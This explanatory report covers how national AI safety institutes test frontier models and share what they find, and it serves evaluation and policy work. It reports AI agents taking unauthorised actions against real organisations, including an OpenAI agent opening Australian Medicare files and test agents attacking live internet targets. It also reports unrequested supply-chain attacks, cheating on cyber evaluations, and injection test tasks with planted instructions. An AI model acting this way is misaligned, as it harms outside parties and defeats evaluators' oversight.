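# Sharing frontier AI capability findings between national safety institutes, with lessons from classified exchange, aviation, nuclear and medical regulation

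## What do AI safety institutes learn about a frontier model?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It focuses mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far, and it often tests them before their public release. Some of its findings matter to people in countries that took no part in the testing. Whether those people learn about the findings depends on the kind of information and who controls it.

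Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years and now has over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. It became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia also have institutes, housed in ministries, public research bodies or, in Singapore's case, a university. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does related work and is also a regulator. These bodies compare testing methods through an international network.

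The EU office has legal powers behind it, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, demand access to test it, and fine a developer that refuses. Most of the other institutes rely on developers' consent. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A developer that gives access voluntarily can also set terms on which version of the model the institute tests, for how many days, with which protections switched off, and what the institute may tell others afterwards. In 2026 access itself came into dispute. Institutes don't need anyone's consent to test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart published a joint test of one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

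### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's hardest cyber test to date, Zero Energy, illustrates what an evaluation involves. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. AISI's public account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), appeared on 1 December with a supporting technical report. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small and weakly defended company, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route.

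The institute spent five months on the cyber range, with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The network belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design, based on the technical report. The network has separate installations of Active Directory, the Microsoft software that controls log-ins and permissions across an organisation's Windows machines, for its corporate, management and research sides. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the individual computers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the architecture. Its reviewers found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque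 más difícil del Reino Unido*, though the article relies on a second-hand summary for this.

Each run started on a machine loaded with Kali Linux, a free toolkit for security testing. The model was connected to the network but had no user name, password or internet access. Its goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research domain by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. It received only that objective. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which in public versions hinder requests for help with attacks, were off.

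GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, reached it in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault cut another short. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, did not reach it in any run. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

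Much of the press led with a different number. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gave the time as five hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explained further down that this was the fastest of the twelve runs, which cost about $50. The usual time was nearly three times as long.

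Even at 15 hours, the result surprised the people who built the range, who had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The agents treated the network as a research problem. They guessed how a hardened service worked, ran experiments to check, applied what they learned from one system to the next, and wrote or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen that behaviour on any earlier range.

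In a blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post, the institute said the result should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), a bigger budget or a human to steer the agent could each improve on it. Because the behaviour was new, the institute also suspected that it had not seen everything these models can do.

That reading needs some care because other conditions made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine, so every run began with part of the outer defence already bypassed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers' term for this, "a position of assumed compromise". The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login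 secrets, was off because it conflicted with the simulation software, and the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. The result is therefore a lower bound on what these models can do in that network, from that starting point, without active defenders. They might achieve less against a company with a competent security team on duty.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, interprets the test similarly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also says that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could breach some British corporate networks on their own.

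According to Diario TI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported that the Prime Minister saw the findings before he spoke about AI on 30 November. The findings became public the next day. The public therefore had access to the model for about two weeks before seeing the findings, although OpenAI says the public version has tighter safeguards than the one tested.

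### Seven kinds of information

An evaluation like this produces several kinds of information, which different parties can release. The last column below shows who can usually release each kind, though the agreement between a developer and an institute can change this. The parties seldom publish these agreements in full.

| Kind of information | In the Zero Energy case | Who usually controls it |
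|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for outside testing by 10 November | The developer, until release |
| Headline finding | Both Astra models can break into a hardened simulated network unaided | The institute for its own tests, the developer for its own |
| Scores with conditions | 12 runs out of 12, median 15.4 hours, safeguards off, no defenders | The institute, within the terms of access |
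| Transcripts | The step-by-step record of each run | The institute holds them; the developer often has a say |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools and token budgets | The institute, plus the developer for any private advice it gave |
| Test tasks | The range itself and the routes through it | The institute, or an intelligence agency whose knowledge went into them |
| Access to the model | A version with its cyber safeguards off | The developer |

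The headline is the easiest of these to pass on, but another government learns fairly little from it alone. OpenAI had already announced a headline finding in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's term for a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Zero Energy result supported that rating for both Astra models. It also added a set of conditions and a check by someone other than the developer.

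The number of runs is one such condition. Twelve successes in twelve tries don't establish a success rate of 100%. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve straight successes is *p*¹², which stays above 5% for any *p* above roughly 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with a model that fails one run in five, a failure rate that would matter little to an attacker paying $168 an attempt.

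Transcripts let an outsider check how a model got its score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a score alone doesn't show whether a model solved a task honestly or took a shortcut. For example, a score of "12 out of 12" doesn't reveal the router error. But a transcript of a successful attack on a hardened Windows network is also close to a set of instructions. If any technique in it relies on a flaw the software's maker hasn't fixed, a careless recipient could do real damage.

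Elicitation means using prompts, tools and compute to bring out the most that a model can do in a test. It can reverse a result. UK AISI plotted the number of steps models completed on The Last Ones against the tokens they spent, and models kept making progress across the budgets it tried, which went up to 100 million tokens for most models. On Zero Energy, a tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have cut off GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about a seventh of the way through. Even the $50 run probably used some 22 million tokens, if the price per token was similar, so that tester would most likely have reported no successes at all. Two institutes that compare scores without comparing token budgets may mistake a difference in budgets for a disagreement about the model.

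Another reason institutes guard their test tasks is that once the solution to a range enters developers' training data, a high score may mean only that the model was trained on the answer. Tests of weapons knowledge or state-level hacking may also draw on information that only an intelligence agency has, in which case the agency decides who sees the questions. Access to the model is the most valuable item in the table because it would let a second institute run its own tests instead of relying on the first institute's findings.

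### Confidential, classified

Two separate systems of secrecy cover this material. Commercially confidential information, such as a launch date or a weakness in a model's safeguards, belongs to a company. Contracts and trade-secret law protect it, the company can agree to disclosure whenever it likes, and the usual remedy for a leak is a lawsuit. Classified information is information a government has marked because its release would harm national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, a leak can be a crime, and the company whose model it concerns cannot lift the marking. The terms are easy to confuse because "Confidential" is also the lowest grade of classified information in the United States, below Secret and Top Secret.

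Under a 2009 executive order, the US government can classify a finding, however alarming, only if it owns or controls the information or had it produced. A developer's measurements of its own model will normally fall outside the order, while a government institute's measurements of the same model could qualify. One evaluation may therefore lead to a public blog post, a confidential annex for the developer and a classified paper for ministers, all about the same runs.

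### Findings and incidents

A capability finding describes what a model can do and the conditions under which it did it, while an incident report records something that has already happened to somebody. In 2026, UK AISI had to write an incident report about its own work. It had run a single cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

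A capability finding would reduce those 122 runs to a success rate for each model, whereas the incident report had to cover who the targets were and whether the activity had stopped. The same behaviour can be a finding or an incident, depending on where it takes place. In September UK AISI reported the finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) that nobody had asked for. Mythos 5's attempt at such an attack was an incident because it took place outside a simulation.

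Definitions are still unsettled. Guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 leaves out cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions made an agent misbehave, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. One was the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened.

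## How can a capability gained in one country endanger others?

A capability that a developer gains in one country can endanger people abroad in five ways. First, outsiders can use the model remotely. Second, they can use it to attack software that every country runs. Third, the capability can spread through theft, copying or open-weight models that catch up. Fourth, agents can act on foreign systems without authorisation, as when an agent from an American company got into Australia's Medicare portal. Nobody in Australia needed to have bought, tested or approved the model. Fifth, governments can misjudge how far a rival has got and act on the mistake. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

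### Remote use

Most frontier models run in data centres that their developers own or rent, and customers use the models over the internet. Someone in one country can therefore use a model from a second country to attack a target in a third. The main obstacles are the developer's account checks and safeguards. Cost appears to be a minor obstacle, judging by the Zero Energy runs. The developer may notice the misuse in its logs, but the victim's government sees only the attack.

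The most recent evidence comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which locked benefit and pension claimants out of online systems. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months together, according to Guardian reports summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank. Neither claim establishes where the attackers were or whose model they used. Some of the increase in reports may also be due to victims learning to look for signs of AI.

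The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) had warned of this and called for urgent action in a joint statement, which the NSA (2026), America's signals-intelligence agency, published on 22 June. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, they expected frontier models to transform hacking within months and said that AI was lowering the barriers for attackers. This was a forecast, although the agencies had better information than most forecasters.

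The home state (the country whose law governs the developer) can narrow this route by cutting off foreign users. Shortly before the Five Eyes statement, the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a block also keeps foreign defenders from using the models.

### Software that every country runs

A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Osaka depend on much the same operating systems, browsers and encryption libraries. If a model finds a flaw in one copy, the same attack will usually work on every other unpatched copy. The software's maker can write a patch, but each owner has to install it. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

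A capability developed in one country has already harmed people in another without AI being involved. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw in Windows, using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that, according to Microsoft, thieves had stolen from it. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and patients had their appointments cancelled.

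Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem in April 2026. Anthropic judged the model better than most people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it held back general release and gave early access to organisations that could repair their systems. These were 12 US technology companies and about 40 other, unnamed organisations. UK AISI tested the model, and a British minister said the government had already acted on the findings. Most European agencies had little or no access, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had been in contact with Anthropic for some weeks before the announcement but had not tested the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said the real impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details.

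The Dutch therefore knew that the capability existed and that it concerned software they probably ran, but not which systems to fix first. They also stood to benefit from the scheme, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, Dutch users get the repair too. Restricted access of this kind protects other countries reasonably well where a big American supplier maintains the software, but less well where a foreign government or a small local supplier has to maintain it.

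### Theft, copying and catching up

Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a very large number of questions. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned on 8 September 2026 that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The US government has an interest in making that accusation, and large-scale copying doesn't by itself establish how much dangerous capability the copies gained.

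Some findings are easier to steal than a model. A new method for breaking a cipher might fit in a short document, and whoever has the document doesn't need the AI that produced it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out this risk and notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking.

Other developers may also reach the same capability independently and publish the weights. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Once the weights are public, users can remove the model's safeguards and run it on private hardware where no developer can monitor it, and nobody can recall the copies. In a joint statement of December 2026, US agencies anticipated widespread use of these capabilities, including by criminals and America's adversaries, according to The Paypers'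 *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

The estimate describes a general trend across cyber tasks, so the gap for any one capability could be shorter or longer. The gap could also widen if developers stop releasing their strongest models, because rivals need to query a model to distil it.

### Agents on foreign systems

Unlike the first three routes, the Medicare case did not require anyone who meant to do harm, or even to copy. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

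OpenAI told Australia about the access 84 days after it happened, which puts the access on about 18 June. The company took between six and eleven weeks to discover what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. During that second delay, the Australian government did not know about the access to its own system, although an American company did. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but only a duty or habit of telling foreign governments promptly would have shortened the second.

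Australia's experience was part of a pattern. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported unplanned or forbidden actions by models under test, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, and UK AISI's own testing affected outsiders too. Tests in one country can affect another because an agent with internet access can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in California.

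This is the best documented of the five routes because the developers reported the cases themselves. The known harm is modest so far, but the record includes only cases that a developer noticed and chose to report.

### Rivals who misjudge each other

Governments can more easily misjudge a rival's AI when capability findings are secret. A government that underestimates the rival's AI will prepare too late, while one that overestimates it may rush its own systems into service or cut short the testing that would have found a fault.

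There is some evidence that one country's progress in AI can surprise another and push it to act in haste. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said US intelligence was caught "off guard" when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. The year before, the Biden administration had worried that Chinese spies and soldiers might move ahead in adopting AI, and had told its own agencies to experiment more aggressively. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* describes both episodes, neither of which shows that anyone came to harm.

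The clearest precedent is the supposed "missile gap" of the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American estimates of the Soviet long-range missile force far exceeded the handful of missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, and this helped to justify a large American build-up. Nuclear regulation offers some experience on the separate question of whether rivals would warn each other about AI. For now, the case for this route relies more on analogy than the case for the others.

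### The encryption disclosures of December 2026

One case involves several of these routes at once. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers into primes. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers, although nobody has built one. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

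On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say when they heard about the discoveries. It isn't public whether an AI model made the discoveries alone or helped human researchers make them.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports two government statements from that day, which differ in tone. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

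The two statements can both be true, because the first was meant for people whose secrets have to last for decades and whose enemies have large budgets, and the second was meant for everybody. A weakness that only a well-funded intelligence service could exploit would be consistent with both statements. This is an inference, but British officials later said something similar.

The NSA also published technical guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. None of those methods had approval for national security systems, and the agency did not claim that anyone had weakened them. It even suggested a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. Readers could still easily mistake the guidance for a list of broken ciphers.

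Late the same evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call. They asked organisations to speed up the migration, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* and ČT24's *USA a Německo vyzývají k rychlému přechodu na odolnější šifrování* reported. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

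Britain's NCSC responded on 3 December by telling organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to its existing deadlines, above all the 1 January 2031 deadline for the highest-priority work. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he also said that the discovery, even if unexpected, fell broadly within the scenarios his agency had been considering.

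Whitehouse also gave the only public account of how an allied government found out. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not say when, so nobody outside government can tell whether Britain had known for months or for a day. He referred questions about who made the discovery, and why the details were still secret, to the NSA.

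Germany's position is less clear. The BSI issued its own call to migrate on 3 December and attributed it to recent publications by AI companies and US security agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Computersicherheit* (2026). It based its assessment on "available information" and said that it could not reliably rule out a break of existing methods in the foreseeable future. It was also still examining claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, according to Reuters' *L'agence allemande chargée de la cybersécurité préconise une transition rapide*. The BSI seems to have been working from public statements, though it may have had a classified briefing that it couldn't mention.

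Anthropic added to the confusion that week by publishing papers, on 30 November, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack those standards. The attack is far out of reach. An IBM researcher in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what it needs. Anthropic's papers concern the replacement for today's encryption, whereas the private disclosures concern encryption that people use now. Whitehouse said the two were unrelated, as did a US official in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. ČT24, the Czech public news channel, nevertheless reported that the American and German authorities were reacting to Anthropic's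 announcement.

The vagueness could also mislead governments. A rival state that read the NSA's statement might conclude that the United States can now decrypt its communications, and it would have no way to check whether this was true.

### How much warning would other countries get?

UK AISI's estimate can be used to calculate roughly how much another government gains from being told early. If a comparable open-weight model appears *L* months after a closed model's release, and a foreign government hears about the capability *n* months after that release, the government has *L* − *n* months of warning. Here *L* is between 4 and 7, and *n* is negative if the government hears before the release.

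Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 March 2027, and open models match it between 1 July and 1 October.

| Date of notice (assumed) | Relative to release | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | One month before | 5 to 8 months |
| 1 March 2027 | Same day | 4 to 7 months |
| 1 May 2027 | Two months after | 2 to 5 months |

The calculation measures only the time until anyone can run the capability without safeguards. Someone who steals the closed model, or who can get past its safeguards on the day of release, could use the capability sooner. A month's notice before release is also generous by current standards. Even UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a few days before the model's release.

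Governments may have less warning than the headlines suggest, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September when the Zero Energy results came out. If the usual lag applies to a task this hard, open models could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. A government that first took notice on 1 December would then have about one to four months of warning.

Whether that is enough depends on what the government has to do. Installing a patch is the quickest job. A 2021 directive gave US federal agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Many organisations take much longer. Microsoft had issued a patch for the WannaCry flaw 59 days before the attack, which still spread around the world. Two months' warning was too little for those victims but five might have been enough, so the three months between the first and last rows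 of the table could determine whether systems are patched in time.

Replacing encryption is far slower. Britain wants organisations to find their vulnerable systems and draw up a plan by 2028, finish the most urgent work by 2031 and complete everything by 2035. The US deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for digital signatures, with 2035 for the rest. The EU recommends finishing high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and nearly all others by the end of 2035, according to silicon.de's *EU-Roadmap für quantensichere Kryptografie*. In December 2026, Britain's 2031 deadline was 49 months away. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, called that "too long" in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*, but even at twice the speed the work would take two years. Eight months' notice would not be enough to finish it,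 but could help a government decide which systems to move first and which to disconnect in the meantime.

Spies can also record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this risk as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration to new encryption will take and *z* the years until someone can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some secrets will come out too early. For example, a health ministry whose records must stay private for 20 years, and which needs five years to migrate, is already late if someone breaks the encryption in 2050. An AI discovery that reduces *z* harms that ministry at once, even if nobody can use the discovery yet.

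### Does private notice add much?

A sceptic could reply that most of this becomes public anyway. Developers announce what their models can do, institutes publish their tests and anyone can try the product. A private message would then give an ally the information a few weeks before it was published, which would change little.

For headline findings this is often right. If UK AISI had told allied governments about GPT-6.2 Astra on the day testing ended, they would have heard 18 days before everyone else. OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the previous model was also public by then. The table partly supports the sceptic too, since a month's advance notice lengthens the warning time by only 14 to 25 per cent compared with hearing on release day. Hearing two months after release shortens it by 29 to 50 per cent, but a government that follows the news should not hear that late.

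The objection is weaker for Mythos. UK AISI published its evaluation within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, so every government in Europe had access to the main finding. The Dutch agency lacked the technical details, which were not going to appear in the press while the flaws remained unfixed. Private notice would have helped the agency only if it had included those details.

In the encryption case, Britain had a classified account of the discovery and Germany, as far as the public record shows, did not. Yet on the same day both told organisations to migrate and said there was no immediate, widespread threat, so the secret briefing seems to have changed the advice very little. It did let Whitehouse say that the discovery was real, that criminals were unlikely to use it and that the British timetable could stand. Germany's BSI was still checking a rumour about RSA and warned that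 deadlines might have to be brought forward. The briefing seems to have given Britain a better idea of how worried to be. Its date is secret, so nobody can say how much extra time it gave Britain.

The objection does not hold in the Medicare case. Services Australia could not have learned from a product launch or published test score that an agent had opened its files in June. OpenAI knew in August, but the Australian government could not start investigating until after 10 September.

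## What do the institutes share today?

When an OpenAI agent opened files on Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, the country's safety institute already belonged to an international network of safety institutes. About three weeks earlier, it had also signed an agreement to exchange information with UK AISI. Arrangements like these have spread testing methods widely, but there is much less public evidence that institutes tell each other what they find in unreleased models.

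### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It grew out of a statement that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy also signed and were possible members, but Kenya took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The German and Dutch cyber agencies, which had very little information when Mythos appeared, are therefore linked to the Network only through the EU AI Office. China is not part of the Network.

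The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four priorities, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate": research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Under testing, the members wrote that their work "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". A member could therefore test a dangerous model and tell nobody without breaking a promise. The statement contains no deadline, no list of findings that members should pass on and no procedure for handling confidential ones.

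In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name. They would now focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name earlier that year, and the narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST, which houses the American institute, later posted its own notice of the principles the members had agreed on.

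Those principles are sensible and fairly general. Evaluators should state what a test is for, make it repeatable, report how uncertain the result is and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which followed the San Diego meeting, lists what information evaluators should and should not share as an open question. The members were mainly concerned with publication, because a detailed account of a test can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. But an institute faces much the same question when it decides what to tell a foreign counterpart.

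The Network completed its first guidance, for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) credits the Australian institute with contributing to the guidance. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a model answers a set of questions and software, often another model, marks the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover a test like Zero Energy. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

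### Testing together

Network members have also run joint tests. The first two, in November 2024 and February 2025, used conversational tasks. The third and largest, later in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists all ten members except the United States as participants, although one of the hacking tests ran on code from the American institute.

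Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of personal information. The institutes tested two models as agents and kept the models' names secret. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. Each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Some were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Others were innocent but ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone when two contacts had the same name. A safe agent would refuse the crime, ignore the planted instruction and ask which person the user meant. All the tools were simulated, so mistakes could not affect anything outside the test.

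Model A passed about 46% of the time on average and Model B about 23%. The best result in any language was roughly 57%, compared with a high of about 99% in the previous exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task.

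Two other models and people fluent in each language marked the agents' work. Model C disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks and Model D on about 28%. The models were usually more lenient than the people, for example classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether it is unsafe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Each institute marked between one and three languages, so an apparent difference between French and Korean may partly reflect who marked them.

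UK AISI led the part on hacking. With the EU AI Office and Australia, it tested two open-source models, E and F, on two public sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Cybench has 40 puzzles of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The three institutes started from the same baseline of ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings, one at a time, to see how they affected the results.

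### Can two institutes' scores be compared?

This design measures how sensitive a score is to each setting. The sensitivities give some idea of how much two institutes' scores would differ if each tested the same model in its own way, but the design doesn't measure that difference itself. Governments would want to know it before comparing results.

One of the settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed. If Model E had scored 65% at the lower temperature, a fall of that size would take it to about 40%. Model F solved 56.5% of Intercode attempts in one baseline, so two institutes using different temperatures could disagree about which model was better at hacking without either having made an error.

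UK AISI's own summary of the exercise, *International joint testing exercise*, names F as the sensitive model and E as the steady one. Somebody probably swapped the labels. Outsiders can't run the models to check because they are anonymous.

Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and both models stopped improving before they had used 1 million tokens. UK AISI warned that more capable models might behave differently, as GPT-6.2 Astra later did on Zero Energy. If the institutes had agreed in 2025 on a common limit of 5 million tokens, their results in late 2026 would have been comparable but would have greatly understated the models' capabilities.

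Some of the differences came from faults in the tests. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrects the name will report higher capability for the same model.

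Chance also affects results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If a second institute gave the same model a similar set of questions and got 87%, the two results would not contradict each other.

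*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that institutes should always mark answers in the same way. They may run the models differently if they want to know the most that each can do, because a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance. They should keep the full logs and record the model's version, the company hosting it, the sampling settings, how much reasoning the model was allowed and whether its safeguards were on. The host matters because two companies can serve nominally the same model with noticeably different abilities.

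Two institutes could follow this advice and still publish different scores. For a dangerous capability, governments should generally act on the higher one. If one institute gets a model to break into a network and another doesn't, the model can do it, provided the successful run was genuine. The institute with the lower score needs the other's settings and logs to find out what it missed, so exchanging scores alone would do little for either institute.

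### Agreements between pairs of countries

Britain and the United States made the first of the main bilateral agreements in April 2024. They promised to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges.

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes went beyond public models by testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They published a joint report on each model, covering biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests, and the reports present the results side by side without combining them into a single score. This is the fullest early case of two governments examining the same unreleased models and sharing the results with each other. Other countries learned less from it, because the reports came out about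 four weeks after the Claude model's launch and two weeks after o1's.

The two institutes have worked together since then, mostly on methods and on models that were already public. They wrote a joint paper on how to analyse the logs of agent tests, which the Network's guidance recommends. They also tested the open-weight Kimi K3 together. They do not appear to have published another joint report on a closed model that both had tested before release, as they did in 2024.

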